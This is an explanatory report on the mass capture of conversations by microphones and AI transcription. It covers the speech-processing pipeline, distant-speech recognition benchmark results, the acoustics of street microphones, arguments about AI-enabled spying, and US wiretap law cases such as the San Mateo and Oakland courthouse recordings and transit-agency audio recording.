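# Mass Capture of Conversations by Microphones and AI: Feasibility, Law and Governance

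## What mass conversation capture means and how it works

Mass conversation capture is the recording or transcribing of talk among many people whom nobody has individually suspected or selected. It requires microphones near people and a way to use the audio. Phones, laptops, doorbells, smart speakers, cars and meeting rooms have had microphones for years, and glasses and pendants now have them too. In the 2020s, software became able to turn much of recorded talk into text, attach the text to speakers and answer questions about it. Much of the material is ambient audio, meaning sound from a place where nobody is deliberately speaking into the device. Many of the voices belong to bystanders, people recorded by a device that someone else owns or wears.

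### Wiretaps and sound detectors

A wiretap starts with a suspect. In the United States, a judge authorises investigators to intercept particular communications for a limited time, and the investigators must limit what they record, keep or read to what the authorised purpose needs, a duty called minimization. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 wiretaps authorised nationwide that year. An original order lasts at most 30 days, but judges can extend it, and the average installed wiretap ran for 47 days.

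Even a targeted wiretap picks up plenty of talk that has nothing to do with a crime. In one federal murder investigation in California, a single wiretap intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a National Research Council report requested by the US intelligence community, calls collection "bulk" when a significant share of the data has no connection to current targets. It describes targeted and bulk collection as a continuum with no bright line between them. The report also rejects the White House's definition, which depended on whether collectors used any selection term, because a term as broad as "Syria" would then make the collection "targeted". Similarly, a recorder that saves everything people say on one street corner after midnight follows a selection rule, but it is still mass capture because almost nobody on the recording is of interest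 to anyone.

Sound event detection software labels sounds such as gunshots or screams without transcribing words, so its output looks like "gunshot, 02:14, this junction". The same microphone could be used for either detection or transcription. The difference is which software runs and how much audio the operator keeps, neither of which a passer-by can see.

### One sentence, from the air to the archive

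In a hypothetical case, two friends are talking in a café. A stranger at the next table has put down a phone running an app to take notes on the stranger's own meeting. One friend says, "I'm seeing a lawyer on Thursday, but don't tell Daniel."

The phone's microphone turns changes in air pressure into numbers, typically 16,000 a second for speech software. It picks up the whole room, so the sentence is mixed with the noise of the coffee machine, the music and the stranger's own voice, which is louder because it is closer. Engineers describe the mixture by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is how much louder the wanted speech is than everything else at the microphone, in decibels. A smart speaker normally sends nothing onward until it detects a wake word, the phrase that starts a recording, but the note-taking app doesn't wait for one.

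Next, software marks which stretches contain speech and drops the rest. *An Omnilingual-ASR-Based Speech-LLM System for the 2nd MLC-SLM Challenge* (2026) describes a competition entry for transcribing phone calls that begins this way. The system then does diarization, which means working out who spoke when. It cuts the speech into short pieces, computes a string of numbers describing the voice in each, groups pieces with similar numbers, and gives the groups anonymous labels, Speaker1 and Speaker2. The designers could fix the number of speakers at two because each call had two people on it, but the number of people talking near the phone in the café isn't known in advance.

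When voices overlap, a system must do more than group speech by speaker. Speech separation, in the strict sense, splits a recording into one signal for each voice. *Grounding Spoken LLMs in Multi-Speaker Audio via Diarization Conditioning* (Polok, Cornell et al., 2026) uses another approach for meetings recorded with distant microphones. Diarization first estimates, for one chosen person, the probability that each moment contains silence, that person alone, other people, or an overlap. The model uses these probabilities to pick out the chosen person's voice, then runs again for the next person.

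Transcription turns each stretch of speech into text, and a small error here can do real harm. A transcript that reads "I'm seeing Laura on Thursday, but don't tell Daniel" sounds close to the original but means something different. Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, is the number of words the software wrongly substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number spoken. In this case it would be two errors in ten words, regardless of how much they change the meaning.

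Some newer systems combine these steps. *DiaScriber* (2026) describes a single model that outputs who said what and when. Polok and colleagues judge that chains of separate programs still perform better and dominate the field's competitions. Unlike these chains, the combined models can take instructions, such as a request for a summary.

So far the transcript labels the friend only as "Speaker 3". Speaker identification can supply her name by comparing her voice with a voiceprint, a numerical description of a known person's voice. This fails if nobody holds a voiceprint of her, but the conversation itself can also reveal her name. If the other friend answers "Good luck, Priya", the transcript identifies her, and it already contains Daniel's name.

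The next step is storage, which varies by device. Some devices hold sound only in a rolling buffer, where new audio continuously overwrites the old after a fixed time. Others process the audio on the device, so the recording need not leave the phone, though the text may. An hour of uncompressed speech takes up about 115 megabytes, while its transcript, at roughly 9,000 words, needs only about 50 kilobytes.

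Authorities disagree about whether a buffer already counts as capture. The National Research Council committee treated data as collected only once an agency had stored it for more than a few hours. The European Court of Human Rights set the threshold much earlier in a 2021 case about British interception of online communications. According to The Data Brief's *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021), the court held that the right to private life applies from the first interception, and that the interference grows through filtering, examination and continued use. The European view fits microphones better, because an app can delete its audio within seconds and still keep nearly all the private content in a transcript.

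Older search tools matched words, but a language model can match meaning, so a query about legal trouble can find the friend's remark even though the two share no words. The model can also summarise. Polok and colleagues tested a model called Dixtral on meeting recordings from distant microphones, asking questions such as what one speaker had suggested about elderly people. It answered 55 percent of the content questions correctly without special training, and 73 percent after training on similar questions. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 55 percent on the distant recordings and 68 percent when each speaker had a close microphone. Another language model graded the answers, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Dixtral is also built on a model of about three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so its scores are a poor guide to how well the technique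 could work.

Errors from earlier stages carry over into later ones. If diarization attributes the sentence to the stranger, the stranger's meeting notes may contain a fluent but false statement that the stranger is seeing a lawyer and hiding it from Daniel. Someone who reads only the summary has no way to notice the error.

### The shortage of listeners

In December 2023, Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, made an argument that depends mostly on the last two stages. The essay, Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, separates two jobs that a private detective might do. A surveillance report covers where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while a spying report covers what they said. The internet made surveillance cheap because phones and payment cards generate those records anyway and computers can sort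 them. Spying stayed expensive because a person had to listen. In an interview, Malwarebytes' *In conversation*, Schneier added that computers could do little with the content of talk beyond keyword searches, and that there weren't enough humans to listen to everything.

On this view, AI makes up for the shortage of human listeners. Saved conversations also make it possible to spy on people retroactively. One of Schneier's sample queries is "Person A did something; check if someone told them to do it."

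The historical part of the claim holds up fairly well. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had few scruples about listening in, but its capacity was limited. According to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from the German federal archives, its department for domestic phone tapping had just over 1,000 staff in 1989 and could tap at most 4,000 calls at once. It had nowhere near enough people to analyse that many. Bugging rooms took more technical work than tapping phones, and the Stasi did it much less often. Both labour and equipment therefore limited surveillance, though Schneier's account tends to leave out equipment.

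The FBI ran into the same shortage without trying to record whole populations. Nearly all of its counterterrorism and counterintelligence audio came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) found that, by March 2005, linguists had not reviewed 707,742 of the roughly 2.6 million hours the bureau had gathered since late 2001, or 27 percent. At the FBI's planning standard of 1,000 hours of audio per linguist per year, one person would need about 700 years to review the backlog.

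The FBI objected that much of the backlog was noise, or material it had never meant to translate unless other information pointed to it. In a statement to Congress, the Department of Justice (2010) also argued that auditors had counted duplicates. It conceded that the bureau lacked the resources to review all its counterintelligence audio, and said that the bureau archived everything for possible later review. This matters more than the size of the backlog, because it shows that scarce labour limited what the FBI listened to much more than what it kept. Cheap machine listening can therefore be used on old recordings as well as new ones.

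*AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026), published in a law journal, repeats Schneier's earlier prediction nearly word for word, but its footnotes now cite products in use. One is meeting software that summarizes conversations. Another is a car company's system that sends passengers' conversations to Google's Gemini, which sorts them by content and raises alerts about risky situations.

In the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, host Patrick McKenzie says that a shortage of translators used to limit the reading of intercepted messages but no longer does. "Practical obscurity" is the protection people get when a remark is technically available but nobody will ever find it, such as one made 48 minutes into an old podcast. McKenzie's example of its loss is a journalist who obtained transcripts of Hillary Clinton's entire podcast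 for less than a dollar. In *The age of spying*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) argues that data governments already hold becomes more revealing even if they collect nothing new. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar point shortly before.

Yank-Jacobs also borrows a wider definition of spying from Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, who defines it as working out what people intend, think and feel from what they say. The evidence that AI can do this is weaker. In the tests by Polok and colleagues, even the specially trained model answered only 48 percent of the questions about emotion correctly, and the answer key relied on emotion labels assigned by another program.

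A bigger gap in the argument is that it deals with interpreting speech and mostly assumes the recording is clear. A podcast guest talks into a good microphone a few inches away, and a phone caller does much the same. The friend in the café does not, and no amount of inexpensive AI interpretation can recover a sentence that the microphone didn't pick up clearly.

Schneier is also too pessimistic about regulation. He ends both versions of the essay by saying that "we" have done nothing to limit mass surveillance and asking why spying would be different. Yet a footnote in the 2026 version cites the European Union's 2016 data protection law, and in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights found fundamental deficiencies in Britain's bulk interception regime, including the lack of independent authorisation. These limits exist, though they may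 be too weak, and how well they work has to be judged case by case.

### Legitimate uses, and what to ask of each case

The same technology has many beneficial uses, which a ban on its components would also block. A hearing aid that picks one voice out of a noisy room performs a kind of speech separation and need not store anything. Live captions let a deaf person follow a conversation, but they require transcribing whoever is talking nearby, including bystanders. Software that drafts consultation notes lets a doctor look at the patient instead of the keyboard, but those notes have to be kept and are among the most sensitive kinds of text. Meeting records need names attached to statements. Emergency services may want a sound detector to report a gunshot before anyone phones, which doesn't require capturing any words.

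These uses require different stages and different amounts of storage, so readers can learn little about a product's risk from its label and more by asking five questions.

- Who owns the microphone? A city, a police force, a technology company and a stranger in a café answer to different laws, and the person speaking may have no dealings with any of them.
- How near is it to the speaker? This largely settles whether there is anything to transcribe.
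- What does the operator keep, and for how long? It could be a label, a few seconds of sound, a transcript, a voiceprint or the full recording.
- Who can search it? A transcript that only its owner can open is a different object from one that an employer, a vendor or the police can query, particularly alongside thousands of others.
- What has restrained its use so far? It may have been a statute, a court, a contract, the engineering or public anger. If it was only the expense of listening, falling prices can remove the restraint without anyone changing a law.

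## How well machines transcribe distant, overlapping talk

When one person speaks into a nearby microphone, transcription software can match or beat human transcribers on several standard tests. Conversation recorded from across a room is much harder to transcribe, because the voices are fainter, echoes blur them and people talk over one another. The best public evidence of how much harder comes from CHiME ("computational hearing in multisource environments"), a series of competitions in which research teams transcribe the same recordings. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the seventh and eighth rounds, held in 2023 and 2024. Nine teams entered 32 systems.

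### The four settings

All four sets of recordings contain spontaneous talk in English. CHiME-6 consists of dinner parties in real homes, where four friends cook, eat and move between rooms for two hours or more while six devices, each with four microphones, record them. DiPCo also has four dinner guests, but they stay in one room with 35 microphones on five devices. In Mixer 6, an interviewer talks to one other person for about 15 minutes among ten assorted recorders, some far from the speakers. NOTSOFAR-1 consists of six-minute office meetings between four to eight people, and the software receives sound from only one tabletop device with seven microphones.

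The speakers also wore microphones, which gave the organisers cleaner sound for writing the correct transcripts. During the evaluation, the software received only the recordings from the distant microphones. The rules barred teams from telling it which setting it was processing, how many people were present or how the microphones were arranged. Someone transcribing recordings from unfamiliar rooms would face roughly the same conditions, except that the teams had already practised on all four kinds of setting.

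### How the scoring works

Written as a formula, word error rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, dropped and added, and N is the number of words spoken. The word error rate can exceed 100 percent because the software can add any number of words.

This formula assumes a single speaker. von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, explain how researchers extend it to conversations. The software labels its speakers anonymously, so the scoring program joins up all the words under each label, tries every way of pairing labels with real people, and keeps the pairing that gives the fewest errors:

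cpWER = the lowest total of S + D + I across all speakers, for any pairing / total words spoken

The CHiME-8 version, called tcpWER, adds a time limit. A transcribed word can match a spoken word only if the two are within about five seconds of each other. Without the limit, a "yes" transcribed in the second minute could count as a match for a "yes" spoken in the fortieth.

These rules heavily penalize attributing speech to the wrong person. If the software transcribes ten words perfectly but gives them to the wrong speaker, the scoring program can count ten missing words for one person and ten extra words for another, a total of 20 errors. Losing the word "don't" from "I'm seeing a lawyer on Thursday, but don't tell Daniel" counts as only one error in ten words, although it reverses the request. As von Neumann and colleagues point out, a missing filler word does little harm and a missing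 negation can change the meaning, yet the metric counts them equally. CHiME-8 at least deletes fillers such as "uhm" before scoring.

### Results in each setting

In *MOVER*, Kamo, Ochiai and colleagues (2025) give exact scores for the best systems from the two leading CHiME-8 teams, NTT and STCON. They also built a combined transcript by having seven systems vote on each word. The last three columns show tcpWER, in percent.

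| Setting | Distant microphones | Time with overlapping speech | NTT | STCON | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiME-6, dinner party across rooms | 24 | 27% | 32.0 | 33.1 | 30.3 |
| DiPCo, dinner party in one room | 35 | 25% | 21.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixer 6, interview | 10 | 14% | 13.7 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| NOTSOFAR-1, office meeting | 7 | 30% | 13.8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |

Systems built only for the office meetings did better still. The best had an error rate of 10.8 percent, and combining nine systems by vote lowered it to 9.9 percent. One device in the middle of a table can therefore produce a fairly good record of a meeting, even with eight people in the room.

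The office meetings had the most overlapping speech and the fewest microphones, so neither factor explains why the dinner parties were so much harder. Cornell and colleagues put much of the difficulty down to diarization, and especially to counting the speakers, on top of the casual speech and the movement between rooms. Figures collected by Wang and Cornell (2026), in *Cross-Talk Speech Reduction, by Separation, for Separation*, give a sense of the size of the problem. One CHiME-7 team had an error rate of 33.5 percent on CHiME-6 when its software had to work out who spoke when, and 23.9 percent when the organisers supplied the answer. (The lower figure also comes from slightly more lenient scoring, without the time limit.)

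Settings that helped the organisers' example systems count speakers in short office meetings made them miscount at long dinner parties, and vice versa. Diarization is still imperfect on easier material too. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Multichannel Distant Speaker Diarization With Heavy-tailed Source Separation Model*, tested their software on meetings recorded by an eight-microphone device on a table. The best versions missed, invented or misattributed speech amounting to about 16 percent of the talking time, and about 20 percent where people overlapped. They scored it in ten-second pieces, so the software did not have to recognise the same voice again half an hour later.

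There are two reasons for caution in applying these scores to large-scale recording. First, most teams ran several transcription models and merged the results, which takes a lot of computing. Even NTT's lightweight entry, which Cornell and colleagues consider the best compromise between accuracy and efficiency, needed about two and a half hours to process one hour of sound, though its designers hadn't optimised it for speed. Second, because all the recordings are in English, and Mixer 6 used only native speakers, the results don't show how much worse the software does with foreign accents or with people who switch languages mid-sentence. In a multilingual city, accents and language switching could matter as much as the microphones.

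### Why every team used guided source separation

All the teams in these two competitions isolated voices with guided source separation, a technique researchers had introduced for an earlier dinner-party challenge in 2018. It works because a voice from one spot in a room reaches each microphone at a slightly different time and strength.

1. Diarization software estimates who is speaking at each moment. These estimates are the "guide".
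2. The program discards the worst microphones. The organisers' version keeps the best 80 percent, judged by how much the loudness of the signal varies, because echo tends to smooth that variation out.
3. It reduces the echo in the remaining signals.
4. It takes one utterance, plus up to several tens of seconds of sound around it, and cuts the sound into small tiles of time and frequency. A statistical model then sorts the tiles by their pattern of differences between microphones, using the guide to limit which speakers could be active.
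5. For every tile, the model gives a probability that it belongs to the wanted speaker.
6. From these probabilities the program computes a beamformer, a weighted sum of the microphone signals that preserves the wanted voice and suppresses as much of everything else as it can.
7. Transcription software processes the cleaned utterance, and the procedure starts again on the next one.

A neural network can also separate voices, and it does so very well on artificial mixtures. To learn, it needs recordings of both the mixture and each clean voice. Real conversations don't provide clean voices, since even a microphone on someone's collar picks up people nearby. Researchers therefore trained these networks on simulated rooms, and the networks tended to distort speech from real rooms in ways that caused transcription errors. Guided source separation needs no training because it fits its model afresh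 to each utterance. Its output is a weighted sum of the microphone signals, which limits how much it can distort a voice.

Wang and Cornell tested several methods on CHiME-6, using the correct speaking times and the organisers' standard transcription model. A single distant microphone with no processing gave an error rate of 62.6 percent. A neural network trained on simulated rooms reduced it to 49.0 percent, and guided source separation with all 24 microphones reduced it to 38.5 percent. The STCON team also tried a neural alternative and found that it mixed up speakers when the talk was fast and the room was noisy. A couple of teams used neural networks to initialise or refine guided separation, but no team replaced it. In a parallel competition limited to office meetings, three teams used other approaches and finished behind the three leaders, all of whom used guided separation.

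One weakness of the technique for mass capture is that it compares recordings from different microphones, so it can't be used when there is only one.

### Neural separation catches up in 2026

Wang and Cornell have since found a way to work with few clean recordings of individual voices. They first train a network to remove other people's voices from each worn-microphone recording. During training, they test whether the cleaned voices, adjusted for how sound travels across the room, add up to what the other microphones recorded. They then use the cleaned voices as targets to train a second network, which needs only the distant microphones once it is trained.

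On CHiME-6, with software estimating who spoke when, this method had an error rate of 28.5 percent, compared with 33.5 percent for guided source separation. Both used the same transcription model, adapted in the same way. Unprocessed sound from microphones the speakers wore gave 27.2 percent, so the distant microphones did almost as well. In these homes, most of the remaining errors seem to come from fast, overlapping talk and from mistakes about who spoke when, and distance seems to add little.

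The homes were unusually well covered, though, with 24 microphones spread around each. The network had also trained on recordings of other dinner parties, made with the same type of device, where every guest wore a microphone. Wang and Cornell tested no other setting. An operator could collect similar training data from volunteers, at some expense, but would have to do so again for each new kind of place.

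The best error rate on CHiME-6 without outside help fell fairly slowly, from 33.5 percent in 2023 to 28.5 percent in 2026. But when Wang and Cornell replaced the organisers' transcription model with a stronger one and adapted it to their recordings, the error rate with known speaking times fell from 30.0 to 19.5 percent, with no change to the microphones or the separation. Anyone who has kept old recordings can get the same kind of improvement by running them through newer software.

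### Several conversations at once

The ninth CHiME competition, in 2026, used recordings made in conditions closer to those of a café. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) describes up to eight people sitting around a table and holding as many as four separate conversations, while a 360-degree camera with a built-in microphone records them from half a metre to two metres away. Software that used only the sound had error rates above 100 percent. The organisers' best example system, which also read lips from the video, had an error rate of 49.9 percent.

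Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026) at Brno University of Technology did considerably better. In *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*, they report an error rate of 33.7 percent on the development recordings. They finished second in the final evaluation, 0.16 percentage points behind the winner. Their software follows one face at a time and uses its lip movements to pick that person's words out of the mixture. The best systems that combine sound and lip-reading have an error rate of 0.9 percent on a standard collection of video clips. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure without giving a buyer any idea of how well the product would work at a party.

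The competition also included working out who was talking to whom. Klement and colleagues gave pairs of their error-ridden transcripts to a language model, asked whether both people were discussing the same topic, and grouped the speakers accordingly. The groupings scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect. When they added random errors to correct transcripts, the score stayed above 0.9 until about 30 percent of the words were wrong. The test was somewhat easy because each group kept to its own topics throughout, but the results suggest that software can often work out who associates with whom from transcripts too inaccurate to quote.

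### Good summaries from bad transcripts

Cornell and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarize every system's transcripts of the NOTSOFAR-1 office meetings, with instructions to write about 200 words on each and preserve who said what. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the summaries against the correct transcripts. Systems with error rates above 50 percent received roughly the same ratings as the best system, which had an error rate of about 11 percent, and most of the differences in ratings were too small to be significant.

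When the researchers randomly deleted half the words from a correct transcript, producing an error rate of 49.8 percent, the summaries got noticeably worse, which is good evidence that half the words in a conversation are not dispensable. The real systems with similar error rates had mostly miscounted the speakers, and under this scoring a correctly transcribed word can count as two errors if it is assigned to the wrong person. Much of what people said was probably still in those transcripts, but attributed to the wrong speakers.

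The ratings also seem to be a poor way to detect wrong names. In another version, the researchers kept all the words but assigned each utterance to a random speaker, which raised the error rate to 114 percent. They report a clear drop in quality only for the versions with deleted words, which implies that shuffling the speakers barely changed the scores. Ratings did fall as error rates rose across individual meetings, with a correlation of about -0.5. But ratings that barely reflect who proposed what are a poor guide to whether a summary would be safe to use against somebody.

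The finding is mostly good news for an operator who wants to sort conversations. Someone searching 10,000 recordings for the few about a planned strike needs only the general topic, and people tend to return to a topic several times, so poor microphones may be good enough. The office meetings were a favourable case because a professional actor guided each one around a set subject. The researchers left out the dinner parties because such rambling talk is hard to summarise. I expect the same approach to work less well on the street or in a kitchen, but probably still well enough for crude sorting.

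Names, negations and quotations are less reliable. A name or a "don't" may occur only once, with nothing around it to help the software recover from a mistake. A language model fills gaps with plausible text, so the summary can read most smoothly where the recording was worst. In the experiment, fluency ratings hardly varied, even for transcripts that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. An investigator who wants to quote someone therefore has to go back to the audio. This complicates privacy rules, because deleting the audio early protects the people on it but also removes the only way to show that a transcript is wrong.

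### Microphones above a street

None of these competitions tests a microphone mounted above a street, where companies place some gunshot sensors. The other CHiME-9 task concerns hearing devices, according to CHiME (2025). Cornell and colleagues list about 30 notable datasets and competitions since 2000. The settings they describe include telephone calls, cars, homes, offices and smart glasses, but no street poles. Without a benchmark, simple acoustics gives a rough answer.

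In open air, sound from a small source spreads out in all directions, and its level at a distance of r metres is

level at r = level at 1 metre - 20 × log10(r)

This is a loss of 6 decibels for every doubling of distance. Suppose a person talks at 60 decibels, measured one metre away, and the noise at the microphone is 60 decibels on a busy street and 40 decibels on a quiet night. These round numbers are illustrative, and real voices and streets vary widely.

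Adding microphones helps speech stand out from noise. If a program aligns the speech from M microphones and adds the signals, the power of the speech grows with the square of M, while the power of unrelated noise grows only with M. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by at most 10 × log10(M) decibels.

| Distance | Speech level | Ratio on a busy street | Ratio on a quiet night | Ideal microphones needed to match the street noise |
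|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 60 dB | 0 dB | +20 dB | 1 |
| 2 m | 54 dB | -6 dB | +14 dB | 4 |
| 8 m | 42 dB | -18 dB | +2 dB | 64 |
| 10 m | 40 dB | -20 dB | 0 dB | 100 |

At ten metres on the busy street, speech is 20 decibels below the noise. Using 100 ideal microphones would only bring it level with the noise, and getting it 10 decibels above would take 1,000. Moving a single microphone from ten metres away to one metre away also gains 20 decibels, which is why a phone on a café table picks up conversation much better than an expensive sensor on a roof.

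The calculation leaves out several factors that make transcription easier than the table suggests. People raise their voices in noisy places, traffic has lulls, and much of its rumble is at lower pitches than the speech sounds that distinguish words. It also leaves out speakers who face away from the microphone, which makes transcription harder. The rule for adding microphones assumes that the noise at each one is unrelated to the noise at the others. When the noise comes mainly from one direction, a beamformer can block it with far fewer microphones than the rule implies. But low rumble reaches neighbouring microphones in nearly identical form, so extra ones help less.

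The formula also ignores echo. Reflections from buildings make the overall sound level fall more slowly, but they arrive late and blur syllables together, so a voice can be louder and still harder to transcribe. A ratio of 0 decibels is not a sharp boundary between success and failure, and no published test shows what word error rate to expect at each ratio from a microphone on a street pole.

Even with generous allowances, a few microphones ten metres up are unlikely to produce usable transcripts of ordinary conversation beside daytime traffic. The odds are better late at night, when two people talking eight metres away would be slightly louder than the background. Shouting changes the result at any hour, because a voice 20 decibels louder than normal would make up for all the loudness lost between one metre and ten.

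## United States wiretap law and talk in public places

A phone on a café table may record the people at the next table clearly enough to transcribe them, so in the United States their remaining protection is mostly legal. It comes mainly from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution and the federal Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968 as Title III of a larger crime law. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, while the Wiretap Act also applies to companies and private citizens. For face-to-face speech, both depend on whether the speakers could reasonably expect privacy, which they sometimes can even on a public street.

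### What the Wiretap Act prohibits

The Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an "oral communication". The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* limits that term to speech by someone who shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting the words, "under circumstances justifying such expectation". Someone who shouts across a station platform probably has no protection.

The Act defines interception as "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication with a device, and "contents" as any information about its substance or meaning. Until 1986, "contents" also included the speakers' identities and the fact that they had talked. Congress deleted those words, so a system that matched voiceprints and logged only who had talked to whom might fall outside the Act. The Act also exempts hearing aids, but only those that correct poor hearing "to not better than normal", so the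 exemption would not cover glasses that let the wearer follow a whisper from across a street.

A recording is lawful under the Act if one participant agrees to it, even if the others don't know about it. This rule, called one-party consent, allows an informant to wear a hidden recorder without a warrant. It doesn't cover a private person who records in order to commit a crime, such as blackmail, or a civil wrong.

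If no participant consents, investigators need a special warrant. Breyer's *Clarifying Order*, a ruling from one of the courthouse cases below, lists the requirements for this warrant beyond the usual probable cause and precise description. Investigators must show that they need electronic surveillance, go through a complicated chain of authorization, and minimize the intrusion on privacy. A microphone that records everyone at a junction could hardly meet these requirements, because almost none of the talk would concern the crime.

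Courts may not admit unlawfully intercepted words, or any evidence derived from them, at trial. Victims can also sue. A court may award the victim's losses plus the violator's profits, $100 for each day of the violation, or $10,000, whichever is greatest. A shop that illegally recorded 500 customers could in theory owe $5 million, at $10,000 each. Congress exempted the federal government from these suits.

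### The expectation-of-privacy test

The test for private speech comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth that Charles Katz used for illegal betting. The government argued that the agents had not searched anything because they never entered the booth. The Supreme Court disagreed, since a person who shuts the door of a booth is entitled to assume that the world is not listening in. Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion supplied the two-part test that courts now use:

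1. The person actually expected privacy.
2. Society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

Congress had *Katz* in mind when it defined oral communication a year later, so judges usually apply the same test under the Act and the Fourth Amendment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1044. Definitions—"Oral Communication"*, Congress thought people could normally expect privacy in their own home or office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. Courts therefore have to decide case by case whether people can expect privacy on pavements, in parks and at bus stops.

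### The microphones outside three courthouses

In 2009 the FBI began investigating property investors in northern California whom informants had accused of rigging foreclosure auctions held outside county courthouses. The investors agreed not to bid against each other and divided the gains afterwards, sometimes in a second, unofficial auction nearby. Agents hid microphones outside three of the courthouses without seeking a judge's approval. Two federal judges in the same district later issued opposite rulings on the recordings ten days apart.

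*Order Suppressing Electronic Surveillance Evidence Collected at San Mateo County Courthouse* (2016), by Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerns recordings that agents made of conversations at the courthouse. At first an informant and an undercover agent wore recorders, which worked well until the suspects fell out with the informant and began to talk out of earshot. Agents then put microphones in a sprinkler box, a planter, parked vehicles and a backpack near the staff entrance. These recorded about 214 hours on at least 28 days over nine months. Nobody listened live or tried to limit the recording to people at the auctions. One microphone picked up two women who were discussing a boyfriend and went quiet whenever someone walked past. Another picked up a judge and a prosecutor talking about caseloads. For half of the 28 days, the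 agents wrote either no report or a two-sentence note.

The investigation had named suspects, but the recording was mass conversation capture on a small scale. Breyer suppressed all of it. The suspects had walked away from the group, whispered, and stopped talking when strangers came near, and even a trained undercover agent could not hear them. Breyer repeatedly invited the government to produce a witness who had overheard the suspects, or an expert on how far their voices carried, and it produced neither. The government first argued that nobody could expect privacy at an outdoor public auction, but later conceded that "it is possible to have a private conversation in a public place".

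In the other ruling, *Pretrial Order No. 3* (2016), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to suppress recordings made at the Oakland and Martinez courthouses. The recordings came from parked vehicles, a light box, a staircase and a bus stop. Hamilton listened to them and heard groups of up to 12 people talking at normal volume or louder, and sometimes laughing. At the bus stop, eight to ten men had to yell over a jackhammer. The recorder did not catch whispered words. Hamilton called the hidden microphones "at the very least unsettling" but found that anyone walking by could have heard what they recorded.

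Breyer put the different outcomes down to different facts, and this is mostly right. Both judges drew on the same six factors from an earlier appeals case:

- how loudly people spoke
- how close others were
- how likely someone was to report the conversation
- what the speakers did to keep it private
- whether a listener would have needed technology to hear it
- where it took place

But the judges also differed in what they expected of each side. Breyer gave weight to the government's failure to find anyone who had overheard the suspects. Hamilton thought it enough that a passer-by could have heard them, and dismissed as "self-serving" two defendants' statements that they had expected privacy.

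Their one disagreement about the law itself was over who may object to a recording. Hamilton turned away a defendant whom the FBI had investigated but whose voice was on none of the tapes. Breyer held in December 2016 that the Act lets a target of surveillance suppress recordings even of other people's conversations. Under Hamilton's narrower rule, anyone challenging a large archive would first have to find their own voice in it, which would be a serious obstacle. Neither rule does much for the two women, who had no trial at which to suppress the recording and might never have learned that it existed.

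Suppressing the recordings did little damage to the government's cases. Joseph Giraudo, the first defendant named in the San Mateo case, pleaded guilty anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Real Estate Investors Sentenced for Rigging Bids* gives his sentence as 15 months in prison and a $2 million fine. In the other case, prosecutors had already promised not to use the courthouse recordings in their main evidence. Both rulings come from trial courts, so they do not bind other judges.

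Hamilton's reasoning is also harder to apply to newer technology. The FBI's microphones were less sensitive than a healthy ear, so words that were clear on the tape must have been fairly loud. With software that separates voices, such as Wang and Cornell's, a clear transcript is weaker evidence that a passer-by could have heard the conversation. The factor about technology should therefore help defendants more often.

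A deeper problem with basing a right on what people expect is that surveillance can change those expectations. Hamilton thought it unrealistic to believe that open conversation can be private when there are cameras on street corners and in nearly every pocket. On that reasoning, a city could reduce its residents' rights by installing more microphones and telling them about it. Breyer tried to prevent this by tying the protection to "traditional circumstances". His approach seems better, because otherwise the law protects people least where surveillance is heaviest, but it depends on judges continuing to agree on what counts as traditional.

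### Microphones on trains and buses

Transit agencies have recorded people much more openly. WGLT (2016) reported that several had been recording passengers for years. New Jersey's state transit agency was recording sound on one light rail line and planned to do so on two more. The three lines carried about 72,000 people per weekday, according to the ACLU of New Jersey, a civil liberties group. Signs in the carriages read "video and audio systems in use" but included nothing about what the agency did with the recordings.

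The agency kept the audio for 30 days before overwriting it. When the recording made the news in April 2016, the agency's interim director defended it as a way to deter crime. WNYC's *Commuter Rail Defends Audio Surveillance Aboard Trains* (2016) quotes him citing terrorist attacks on transit elsewhere. Riders and civil liberties groups kept objecting, and the agency stopped recording audio later that year. Fox News' *Transit agency ends audio recording on light rail vehicles* quotes its statement that doing so "would not in any way compromise" safety, which, if true, suggests that the recording had added little to it.

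Maryland's state transit agency kept recording sound on buses despite similar objections. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the agency began a trial on Baltimore buses although legislators had repeatedly rejected bills to authorise it. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2016) reports that by 2016 the agency was recording sound on 487 of its 750 buses. A bill that year would have allowed only three kinds of recording: within five feet of the driver, when the driver switched the device on after an incident, or when an incident triggered it automatically. The Senate passed it, but LegiScan's *MD SB199* (2016) shows that it died in a House committee.

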